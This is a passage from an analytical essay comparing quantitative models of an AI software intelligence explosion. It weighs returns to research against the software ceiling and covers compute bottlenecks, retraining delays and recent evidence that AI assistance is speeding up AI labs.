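E is the average and Var is the variance. The first part is the variation that would remain if headroom were fixed at its average, and the second is the variation that would remain if x were fixed at its average instead. The third part exists because headroom matters more when x is large.

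With the default ranges, the steps are:

1. Headroom is uniform between 6 and 16 OOMs, so its average is 11 and its variance is 10²/12, or 8.33.
2. Solving 1 − x = e^(−r₀·x) across the log-uniform range for r gives x an average of 0.394 and a variance of 0.154.
3. The returns part is 11² × 0.154, or 18.6. The headroom part is 0.394² × 8.33, or 1.29. The interaction is 8.33 × 0.154, or 1.28.
4. The total is 21.2, which makes the shares 88%, 6% and 6%.

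The fast phase covers 4.3 orders of magnitude on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Learning the exact value of r would remove 88% of the variance on average, while learning the exact headroom would remove only 6%.

Most of the returns share comes from a single question. In the 42% of draws with r below 1, there is no fast phase and the output is zero. The split between these draws and the rest accounts for 72% of the variance in x. The table therefore also gives the shares among the draws with r above 1, and repeats both calculations for the wider headroom range that Davidson tried in his rerun:

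| Headroom range | Draws included | Returns | Headroom | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–16 OOMs | All | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 6–16 OOMs | r above 1 | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| 6–22 OOMs | All | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 6–22 OOMs | r above 1 | 56% | 38% | 6% |

For someone who already accepts that progress will accelerate, headroom therefore contributes much more of the uncertainty than the 6% in the first row. Returns still contribute more than headroom in every row. Among the draws with r above 1, the two contributions would become equal if the upper bound on headroom were about 33 OOMs and the lower bound stayed at 6.

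With all draws included, no uniform range for headroom could make headroom and returns contribute equally, however high its upper bound. Each factor's contribution depends on how widely it varies relative to its own average, and x varies by about as much as its average. A uniform distribution of positive values always varies less than that relative to its average. To match x, a log-uniform distribution for headroom would need an upper bound about 45 times its lower bound, for example 1 and 45 OOMs.

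The shares have other limits too. They depend on the assumption that r falls in a straight line to the ceiling, because that assumption produces the formula for x. They also leave out timing. The inputs f and p don't affect how much progress the fast phase covers, so both have a share of zero here, although f is the most important input for the duration. (The uncertain conversion from OOMs to doublings doesn't affect the shares, because it multiplies all the parts by the same factor.)

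Variance also gives extra weight to large deviations in either direction, which may not match what a reader cares about. If the only question is whether ten years of progress fit into one, the output is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Applying the same formula to Finnveden's two conditions attributes 38% of the variance to returns, 36% to headroom and 26% to the interaction. With r falling steadily towards the ceiling, f at 8 and p at 0.3, the shares become roughly 40%, 20% and 40%. The interaction is large because fitting ten years of progress into one requires both high returns and enough headroom.

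### Returns are easier to measure than the ceiling

Researchers can estimate past returns by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. These estimates rely on measurements of software progress, and the ones Forethought collects vary a lot. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. OpenAI's rougher estimates of the halving time for language translation were 4 and 6 months, and the halving time for the video game Dota was 25 days. For language models, Epoch AI estimates 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months.

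The interval of 5 to 14 months for software's doubling time alone makes the estimate of r uncertain by a factor of 2.8, because the shorter time implies 2.8 times the returns for the same growth in research effort. The growth in effort is also uncertain, since the usual proxy is the number of human researchers in the field. These are ordinary measurement problems, and better records of who worked on what, and with how much computing power, would narrow the estimate.

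There is no comparable way to measure the ceiling. Its estimated range comes from comparisons with the brain and a series of guesses about possible improvements. Software would probably have to get close to the ceiling before the data gave much indication of where it is.

This difference could eventually reverse the ranking. If better data narrowed the starting value of r to between 1.2 and 2.7, while headroom stayed at 6 to 16 OOMs, headroom would account for 51% of the variance in the fast phase's progress and returns for 46%. Returns dominate the uncertainty today partly because nobody has measured them well.

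### What an observed speed-up reveals about returns

Evidence from inside AI companies might help settle the question sooner. The most detailed so far is METR's assessment that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

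The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its assessment. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. If reasoning had already sped up Anthropic's progress before AI assistance did so again, its rate of progress should have doubled twice, but each company sped up only once. The change at Anthropic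 could therefore be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later than at OpenAI, in which case it would be very little evidence of AI improving AI. METR had access to internal evidence that might rule this out, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

Suppose that METR is right and AI assistance caused nearly all of the acceleration. To work out r, one would also need to know how much research labour the AI supplied. Cotra (2026) estimates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

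1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If overall progress doubled without faster growth in compute, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
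3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The last figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported. Cotra describes it as equivalent to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers.

Her second step depends heavily on the assumed weight of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times would need only about 3 to 5 times the labour if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 10 to 39 times if it had a weight of 0.3.

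The returns parameter enters only in the third step. In Davidson and Houlden's notation, the relation is:

```
software speed-up  =  (labour uplift)^α  ×  2^( −(p/r) × extra doublings )
```

The extra doublings are the software doublings beyond those that would have occurred at the old pace. The formula assumes that growth in compute and human staff would have been just enough to sustain that pace.

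This example uses the reported labour uplift of 12, sets α to 0.5 and p to 0.3, and assumes that the acceleration has lasted six months. Software used to double four times a year. If it now improves twice as fast, it has made two extra doublings, and the formula gives an r of about 0.8. A speed-up of 2.5 gives an r of 1.9, and a speed-up of 3 gives 5.8. Cotra's range for the software speed-up is therefore compatible with an r anywhere from below 1 to above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

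The estimate is so sensitive because software has doubled only a few extra times so far. Most of the speed-up comes from the added labour, and r determines only how much of that gain has been lost as problems got harder. After ten or twenty extra doublings, that loss would be much larger and easier to measure.

### What a speed-up reveals about the ceiling

Headroom doesn't appear in the formula and affects the pace only gradually, by determining how fast r falls. Even after full automation, with the other inputs at their median values, a run with 16 years of headroom would be only about 15% faster after ten doublings than a run with 6 years. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

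METR looked for signs that progress might soon stall. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against a ceiling only a few doublings away, but it can't distinguish 6 orders of magnitude of headroom from 16, because neither would cause a noticeable slowdown yet.

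The absence of a speed-up is just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

This report is consistent with a low r, since AI labour might only have made up for ideas getting harder to find. It is also consistent with a high r if people still have to take part in most of the work. They would then limit the pace of research however quickly AI did the rest, and the feedback loop would have hardly started. Steady progress is compatible with any amount of headroom too, provided that software isn't already close to the limit.

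The company's account also changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the systems' successors. Such help could speed up research whether r is above or below 1.

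## Sensitivity results from other takeoff models

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation at full automation and keep the stock of chips fixed. Other researchers start with today's partial automation and let computing power grow. They also measure how long AI takes to move between milestones, rather than how much progress happens in a year. Few of their sensitivity results therefore concern headroom directly, but several help show when a software limit matters.

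### When better research taste is enough for acceleration

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The simulation runs from the present through automated coding (AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff) to superintelligence. The developers define superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional.

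Once AI does all the coding, a shortage of chips for experiments increasingly holds research back. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. An AI with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. In simplified form, the feedback loop is:

```
research effort              =  taste × experiment throughput
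taste                        ∝  (effective compute)^m
rate of change of software   =  research effort × S^(1−β)
```

S and β mean the same as in Davidson and Houlden's equations. The new quantity, m, is how many times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If computing power and experiment throughput stay fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is above β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates from better judgement alone, which the developers call a taste-only singularity.

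Davidson and Houlden's growth rate has the same form, with the parallel-labour exponent p in place of m, so the ratio m/β corresponds to their returns parameter r. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the ratio is 0.79. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research then takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or 1.2, times as long as the one before.

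Lifland's simulations vary his uncertain inputs, and successive doublings get shorter in 38% of them. In 17%, each doubling takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last, which requires a ratio of about 2 or more. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, r starts above 1 in 58% of draws and above 2 in 27%, so Lifland is less confident of acceleration at both thresholds.

The two teams estimate this ratio from different evidence. Davidson and Houlden start from trends in efficiency and convert every gain into extra parallel researchers. The AI Futures developers consider the quality of research taste a much more natural unit. They estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This avoids equating one brilliant researcher with many mediocre ones, but it assumes that research taste will follow the same pattern as those other abilities.

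### Fast takeoffs without acceleration

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. The median run takes about five years. Many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly because computing power keeps growing.

At Lifland's medians, each doubling of software lowers the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.067, where 0.067 is the difference between β and m. Each doubling of training compute raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.248, because taste depends on effective compute. One doubling of compute therefore cancels the slowdown from 3.7 doublings of software, not counting the extra experiments that new chips allow. With a fixed stock of chips, the same run would slow down from the start.

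A comparison with the group's older *AI 2027* model points the same way. Only 17% of the new simulations have doublings that shrink as sharply as in the older model's median case, which left out growth in compute. Yet the newer model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the older one's median. (This is a different 38% from the chance of a taste-only singularity.)

Lifland's own forecast is faster than his model's. He gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of automated coding and 60% within three years. The model leaves out automated chip design, automated chip production and wider economic automation, all of which could add computing power during the takeoff. He thinks a year may be enough for them to matter, and he raises the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure.

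### What changes the length of the takeoff

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by the count in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Thomas Kwa, who wrote that research note, also summarised how sensitive the bigger model is to its inputs. The time from automated coding to superintelligence depends very strongly on the taste slope, which is how much an AI's research taste improves with each increase in effective compute. Kwa lists six other inputs that could stretch this period to more than 6.5 years:

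- how far beyond a superhuman AI researcher an AI must get before it outperforms top experts at virtually everything
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much better the top human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, for which the developers' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace
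- how good the AI's research taste is when coding is first automated

None of these seven inputs is a limit on software or research taste. The model does include limits on taste, and progress levels off as AI approaches them. The developers leave these limits out when they calculate the chance of a taste-only singularity, explaining that they usually slow the takeoff to superintelligence somewhat but don't greatly affect it.

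That is a qualitative judgement, not a test of a range of limits, but it fits Davidson and Houlden's model, where a ceiling has little effect on progress that ends well short of it. The first input on Kwa's list involves the distance to the finish line instead. Increasing that distance lengthens every run that has to cross the line, whereas moving a distant ceiling may hardly change the path.

An exchange under the model's announcement shows that an input can affect the takeoff without being part of the software loop. Kwa noticed that changing the setting for how quickly AI's coding ability grows also lengthened the time from automated coding to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. To test whether the later start was responsible, another commenter delayed automated coding to around the beginning of 2040 in two different ways. In both runs, superintelligence came four years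 and two months after automated coding. The likely reason is that compute grows more slowly by 2040, so a takeoff that begins then gets less help from new chips.

The developers also correlate some of this model's inputs, assuming that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. Among simulations that automate coding as early as 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink more sharply than in the older model's median case, compared with 17% of all simulations. Davidson and Houlden draw each input separately, so a fast start in their model doesn't make high returns more likely.

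### How the 2026 updates moved the inputs

The first revision of 2026 mostly changed the forecast dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones changed little. Kokotajlo also made small changes to the takeoff inputs, which made his predicted takeoff slightly faster.

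The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the takeoff part of the model in two partly offsetting ways. The developers began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can use improved software, which made the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from a new test of AI research taste led Lifland to raise his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised his estimate of the ratio of top human researchers' taste to the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4.

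In the model's equations, m is proportional to the taste slope times the logarithm of that factor. The next table uses this relationship to estimate m/β for each of the group's three forecasters. These new calculations hold β at Lifland's 0.315 and assume that the conversion from taste slope to m hasn't changed, so they show only the effect of the two taste inputs, not each person's full forecast.

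| Forecaster's median inputs | Taste slope | Top ÷ median taste | m/β | Each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.91 | 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 | 8% less time |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 11% less time |

Their medians fall on both sides of the threshold, although all three use the same model and much the same evidence. A fairly small disagreement about research taste is therefore enough to determine whether the median run accelerates without more chips. The equivalent disagreement in Davidson and Houlden's model would be about whether r starts at 0.9 or 1.2.

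### A simpler model with no ceiling

Kwa built the model in his METR note partly because he found the larger model hard to understand. His has eight parameters and forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. He doesn't offer it as a takeoff model because it has no separate variable for research taste. Its equation for software progress also has no ceiling, so β stays the same however far software improves.

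His median date is in 2032. The two inputs that move it most are β and how much software has to improve to automate more of the work. He tested each input while the others varied over their ranges:

- With β at 0.9, close to the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, the median date moves to 2034.
- The date moves into 2036 only if raising the automated share of research from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency.

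The other inputs matter much less, including the relative weight of labour and compute in research. Kwa explains that this weight makes little difference because labour and compute both grow quickly, through automation and new chips. The result depends on compute growing, because with a fixed stock of chips only extra labour can speed up research, and its weight helps determine whether progress accelerates at all.

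Kwa's input ranges rule out a software-only explosion. As AI nears full automation in his model, the share of work left for humans is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to a power v, and each remaining task gets correspondingly more human labour. Let α be the number of times the pace of research doubles when labour doubles. Software progress then accelerates on fixed chips only if α × v is greater than β. Even the most favourable values in his ranges, 0.35 for α, 0.67 for v and 0.3 for β, make α × v only 0.78 times β. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions under which growth cannot be faster than exponential unless the inputs themselves grow that fast.

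Even so, most of his simulations improve software efficiency by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, or 3 to 7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson and Houlden's lowest ceiling is about 9 OOMs above 2025 software. Kwa's fastest typical runs would stay below that ceiling, but if returns fell linearly towards it, the returns would drop by about three quarters over 7 OOMs. The lack of a ceiling could therefore make his forecasts for 2035 too high without much affecting the date of 99% automation in runs that get there early.

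### The Full Takeoff Model and its hardware limit

Before his paper with Houlden, Davidson had used the rule that returns fall steadily to zero at a limit. He applied it to both hardware and software in the Full Takeoff Model, which he describes in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023).

In his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, his main measure of takeoff speed is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. This period largely comes before Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins, and it includes growing investment, better chips and the effects of partial automation.

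Davidson reports that introducing a physical limit on hardware doesn't significantly affect the model's results, as long as the limit is at least 10^25 operations per dollar. He also notes that one could rent a chip performing about 10^14 operations per second for a dollar an hour, which works out at 3.6 × 10^17 operations per dollar. The result therefore covers limits more than 7 OOMs above that figure.

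This result is not about the software ceiling. The software and hardware limits follow the same rule, but software and hardware have different returns and different amounts of room left. The result also measures a different outcome, the time until AI can do all cognitive tasks. AI may reach that point long before either software or hardware progress approaches its limit.

Davidson explains that takeoff speed depends on how much computing power AI needs at each stage of automation, how fast human investment rises, and how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold everything else back. He knew of no simple formula for their combined effect, so he relied on simulations that Epoch AI programmed and ran. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, which Epoch AI considers especially important. It also describes a parameter-importance analysis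 that Epoch AI calls "superficial", which is a good reason not to treat the old ranking of inputs as a precedent for newer models.

The assumed amount of duplicated work among parallel researchers often matters less than it seems to, because in Davidson's algebra it doesn't change predicted long-run growth. More duplication should mean that extra investment produces less progress. But it also means that returns must have been higher to produce the growth in performance already observed, and the two effects cancel when Davidson uses both estimates to forecast. Duplication still affects the timing, because progress responds more slowly when investment suddenly starts to grow faster.

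### GATE and Greenblatt's objection

Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of AI and the economy, adds a financial feedback loop in which companies invest revenue from automation in chip factories, which provide the computing power for further automation. GATE models software progress with a growth equation in which research effort improves software but new ideas get harder to find. Better software multiplies the value of the chips.

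Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE's technical report in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought the model handled revenue and factory building better than earlier ones, but couldn't tell how it handled the questions about takeoff he considered hardest and most important. The first he named was how returns to software research fall as software approaches its limits. He also asked how AI gets better at research as developers train it with more compute, and whether AI could speed up chip factory construction.

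As far as he could tell, GATE's assumptions on these points amounted to ignoring superhuman speed and quality, and he called them "fatal". If he is right, even a careful test of GATE's software limit would reveal little about a run that goes far beyond human ability, where Davidson and Houlden's ceiling has its largest effects.

Greenblatt spent about three hours on his review of GATE and skimmed some sections, so he may have caused some of his own confusion. But when he tried the online version, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. He couldn't work out which inputs made GATE differ from earlier models, and he suspected that he disagreed with its structure in ways that changing the inputs couldn't fix. A slow forecast from GATE is therefore only weak evidence that software has little room to improve, because other assumptions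 could produce the same result.

### Which results carry over

The models differ so much in what they measure that a single ranking of inputs would be misleading:

| Model | Outcome | Computing power | Where a software limit enters | Most important inputs | Reported effect of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | AI progress within a fixed time | Fixed | Returns fall steadily to zero at the ceiling | Returns; also headroom for ten years in one | Small for three years of progress, large for ten |
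| AI Futures Model | Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Grows | Limits on research taste | How fast research taste improves | Usually not large, but slows progress somewhat |
| METR | Date of 99% automation | Grows | No limit | β and how easily better software automates more work | None, since there is no limit to vary |
| Full Takeoff Model | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Grows | Returns fall steadily to zero at the limit | Compute requirements, investment and bottlenecks, according to Davidson | Small for distant hardware limits |
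| GATE | Automation and economic growth | Grows | Unclear to Greenblatt | Unclear to Greenblatt | None in Greenblatt's review |

The condition for acceleration on fixed chips carries over best to other models, whether they represent better software as more researchers or as better research taste. This supports treating returns as the main uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, but the models share so much of their mathematics that their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

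The finding that a distant limit has little effect on a nearer milestone probably carries over too. It appears in Davidson and Houlden's results for three years of progress, in the AI Futures developers' judgement about superintelligence, and in Davidson's result for hardware. Only Davidson and Houlden's results come from reruns with different amounts of software headroom.

The other models measure how long AI takes to reach a milestone, not how far it gets beyond it, so their results can't show headroom's large effect on ten or more years of progress. The probabilities can't be carried over between models either, because when compute is growing, even a run with returns below 1 can reach superintelligence within a few years.

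## Constraints that can end the acceleration before the ceiling

The distance to the ceiling affects a forecast only if nothing else stops the acceleration first. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, nothing else can. A fixed stock of chips never stops extra researchers from helping, and there is no minimum time for training a model or for completing a round of improvement. If any of these limits is real and binds early, it can matter more than whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 OOMs away. (Data could be a constraint too, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that it would only slow progress.)

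### When extra researchers run out of experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. If labour gets 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

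The usual formula, with equal weights for both inputs, is:

```
pace of research  =  [ ½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)        where ρ = 1 − 1/σ
```

C is compute for experiments and L is cognitive labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With C fixed at 1, the pace therefore cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|), no matter how many researchers there are or how capable they are.

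Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, which makes ρ zero and turns the formula into a product of powers. Each doubling of labour then always raises research input by the same factor. This assumption, which they acknowledge is important, keeps the mathematics simple because the growth rate becomes a power of the software level. It also fits long-run economic growth fairly well.

The next table gives results for lower values of σ. Its last three columns are new calculations based on the 900-fold increase in labour at full automation. The calculations use the value of r that applies while labour's weight is one half, its current weight in the formula.

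| ρ | σ | Highest possible pace | Pace with 900 times the labour | r needed for acceleration at full automation | Share of draws above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit | 30 | 1.0 | 58% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 | 1.5 | 40% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 2.4 | 18% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0% |

The required r rises because labour loses weight as it becomes abundant. With ρ at −0.2, a 1% increase in labour raises research input by 0.5% today, but by only 0.2% once there is 900 times as much labour. The feedback loop is then less than half as strong. (Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of r somewhat to allow for fixed compute, so the table may count part of the effect twice.)

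If ρ is −0.4, headroom doesn't affect the headline results. Achieving three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its old pace, but the limit is 5.7 times. Achieving ten years of progress in one year requires 20 times the old pace. Even if ρ is −0.2, reaching that pace would take over 100,000 times today's labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

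### The one-OOM view and Davidson's reply

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett take roughly this position in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at about 3 to 4 times per year, which suggests that experiments matter. They found no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is about 0.7. They think a value that low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved by one OOM.

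They don't show the calculation, but the formula above gives a similar answer. If AI labour starts out equal to today's human labour, ρ is −0.4 and r is 1.2, progress stops accelerating once software is 2.3 times better. For the acceleration to last a full OOM, r would have to be about 1.8. Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low-quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but they treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

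Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Several of his arguments concern the borrowed number:

- Studies of other industries usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would change it by many OOMs.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the company's best would speed up progress sixfold.
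- Estimates over longer periods give a higher σ, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Progress, he says, didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck, though the number of researchers was also growing in that period.

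Davidson also objects to the speed limit that the manufacturing figure implies. He thinks a limit below 10 times today's pace is implausible because abundant labour could design better experiments, shrink them or stop them early. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, based on his judgement and conversations with researchers, but accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low limit.

He lists his arguments roughly from least to most important, and the last one is that AI can improve by several routes. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, for example, or get much further with better scaffolding. A shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it blocked every route.

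Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages, because the pace of research differs little across his range of ρ until labour has grown by about 5 OOMs. That seems too optimistic, since the table shows that lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 cuts both the pace at full automation and the chance of further acceleration to about a third. In his overall forecast, which is more cautious, he gives a 10–40% chance of at least 5 OOMs of growth in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

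### What the estimates of 2025 and 2026 add

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so the change in compute per employee indicates how easily companies substituted compute for researchers.

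The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, depends on how the compute input is measured. Using total research compute gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. Using the number of experiments near the size of frontier models gives −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

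We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. They report that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but not clearly different from it.

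Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether limited compute would end the acceleration. A software-driven explosion looks impossible to them if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research might improve their methods for doing so.

Compute can also matter a great deal when σ is exactly 1. A calculation summarised in a comment on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. The post itself proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, which would measure the effect much more directly than company accounts can.

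Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat bottlenecks as links in the feedback loop that weaken over time. In their tentative calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, with the effect growing recently. Even if the effect passes 15%, a shortage of experiments could later reduce it again.

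All of this concerns how labour and compute combine at one moment, but *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects that an explosion also depends on how much the accumulated stock of ideas makes the same chips more productive. If better algorithms let each experiment use less compute without making it less informative, C in the formula grows too, and the cap rises with it. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste eases the shortage by getting more out of each experiment. Tadepalli leaves out experiment and training bottlenecks.

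Plausible values of σ therefore range from those that imply a bottleneck severe enough to make headroom irrelevant to those that imply no bottleneck. The published percentages don't reflect this uncertainty, because every run uses a σ of 1.

### Training each new model

A company often has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, and training runs can take three months or more. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the entire fast phase takes about three months when r is 3.6 and the initial speed-up is 8.

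Their retraining variant handles this by having the company use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose software normally doubles five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole process to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

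In the equations, this replaces the doubling-time exponent e = p(1/r − 1) with e/(1 + |e|). The results hardly change:

| Progress achieved | Main model | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 56% | 57% |
| 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% |

Although retraining is an extra obstacle, it makes ten years of progress slightly more likely. This is probably because the new exponent also reduces the slowdown near the ceiling, assuming a company lets training take longer again as progress slows. In the main model with the median inputs, the last doubling takes about 1,700 times as long as the one before it, compared with about 1.9 times as long with retraining. The smaller slowdown helps runs that need most of their headroom, so part of the small increase has little to do with how quickly anyone can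 train a model.

The variant also assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time of full automation. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which introduced the method, tests what happens if they haven't. It uses a toy model that has no ceiling and in which the pace of progress doubles with every three doublings of software. If improvements take effect at once, software becomes infinitely good after 5 months. With retraining, this takes 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if the run lasts 100 days. A sudden jump to full automation could therefore double or triple the length of the explosion.

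Companies can avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how much such workarounds can achieve.

### The time for one full cycle

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, describes feedback between AI systems as a repeating cycle. A system improves the software, someone puts the improvement to use, and only then can the better system start on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

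Suppose that every cycle takes a month and squares the level of software, taking it from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million. The doubling time falls towards zero, but software is still finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles fit before it. To reach a vertical asymptote, where software becomes infinite at a finite time, the cycles have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … months do, because they add up to two months, but cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … months shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

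However large the gain in each cycle, there is no asymptote unless the cycles shrink fast enough. If they do, even a fixed gain per cycle is sufficient. The equations behind Davidson and Houlden's model can't represent the difference between these cases because they describe continuous feedback, in which every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next.

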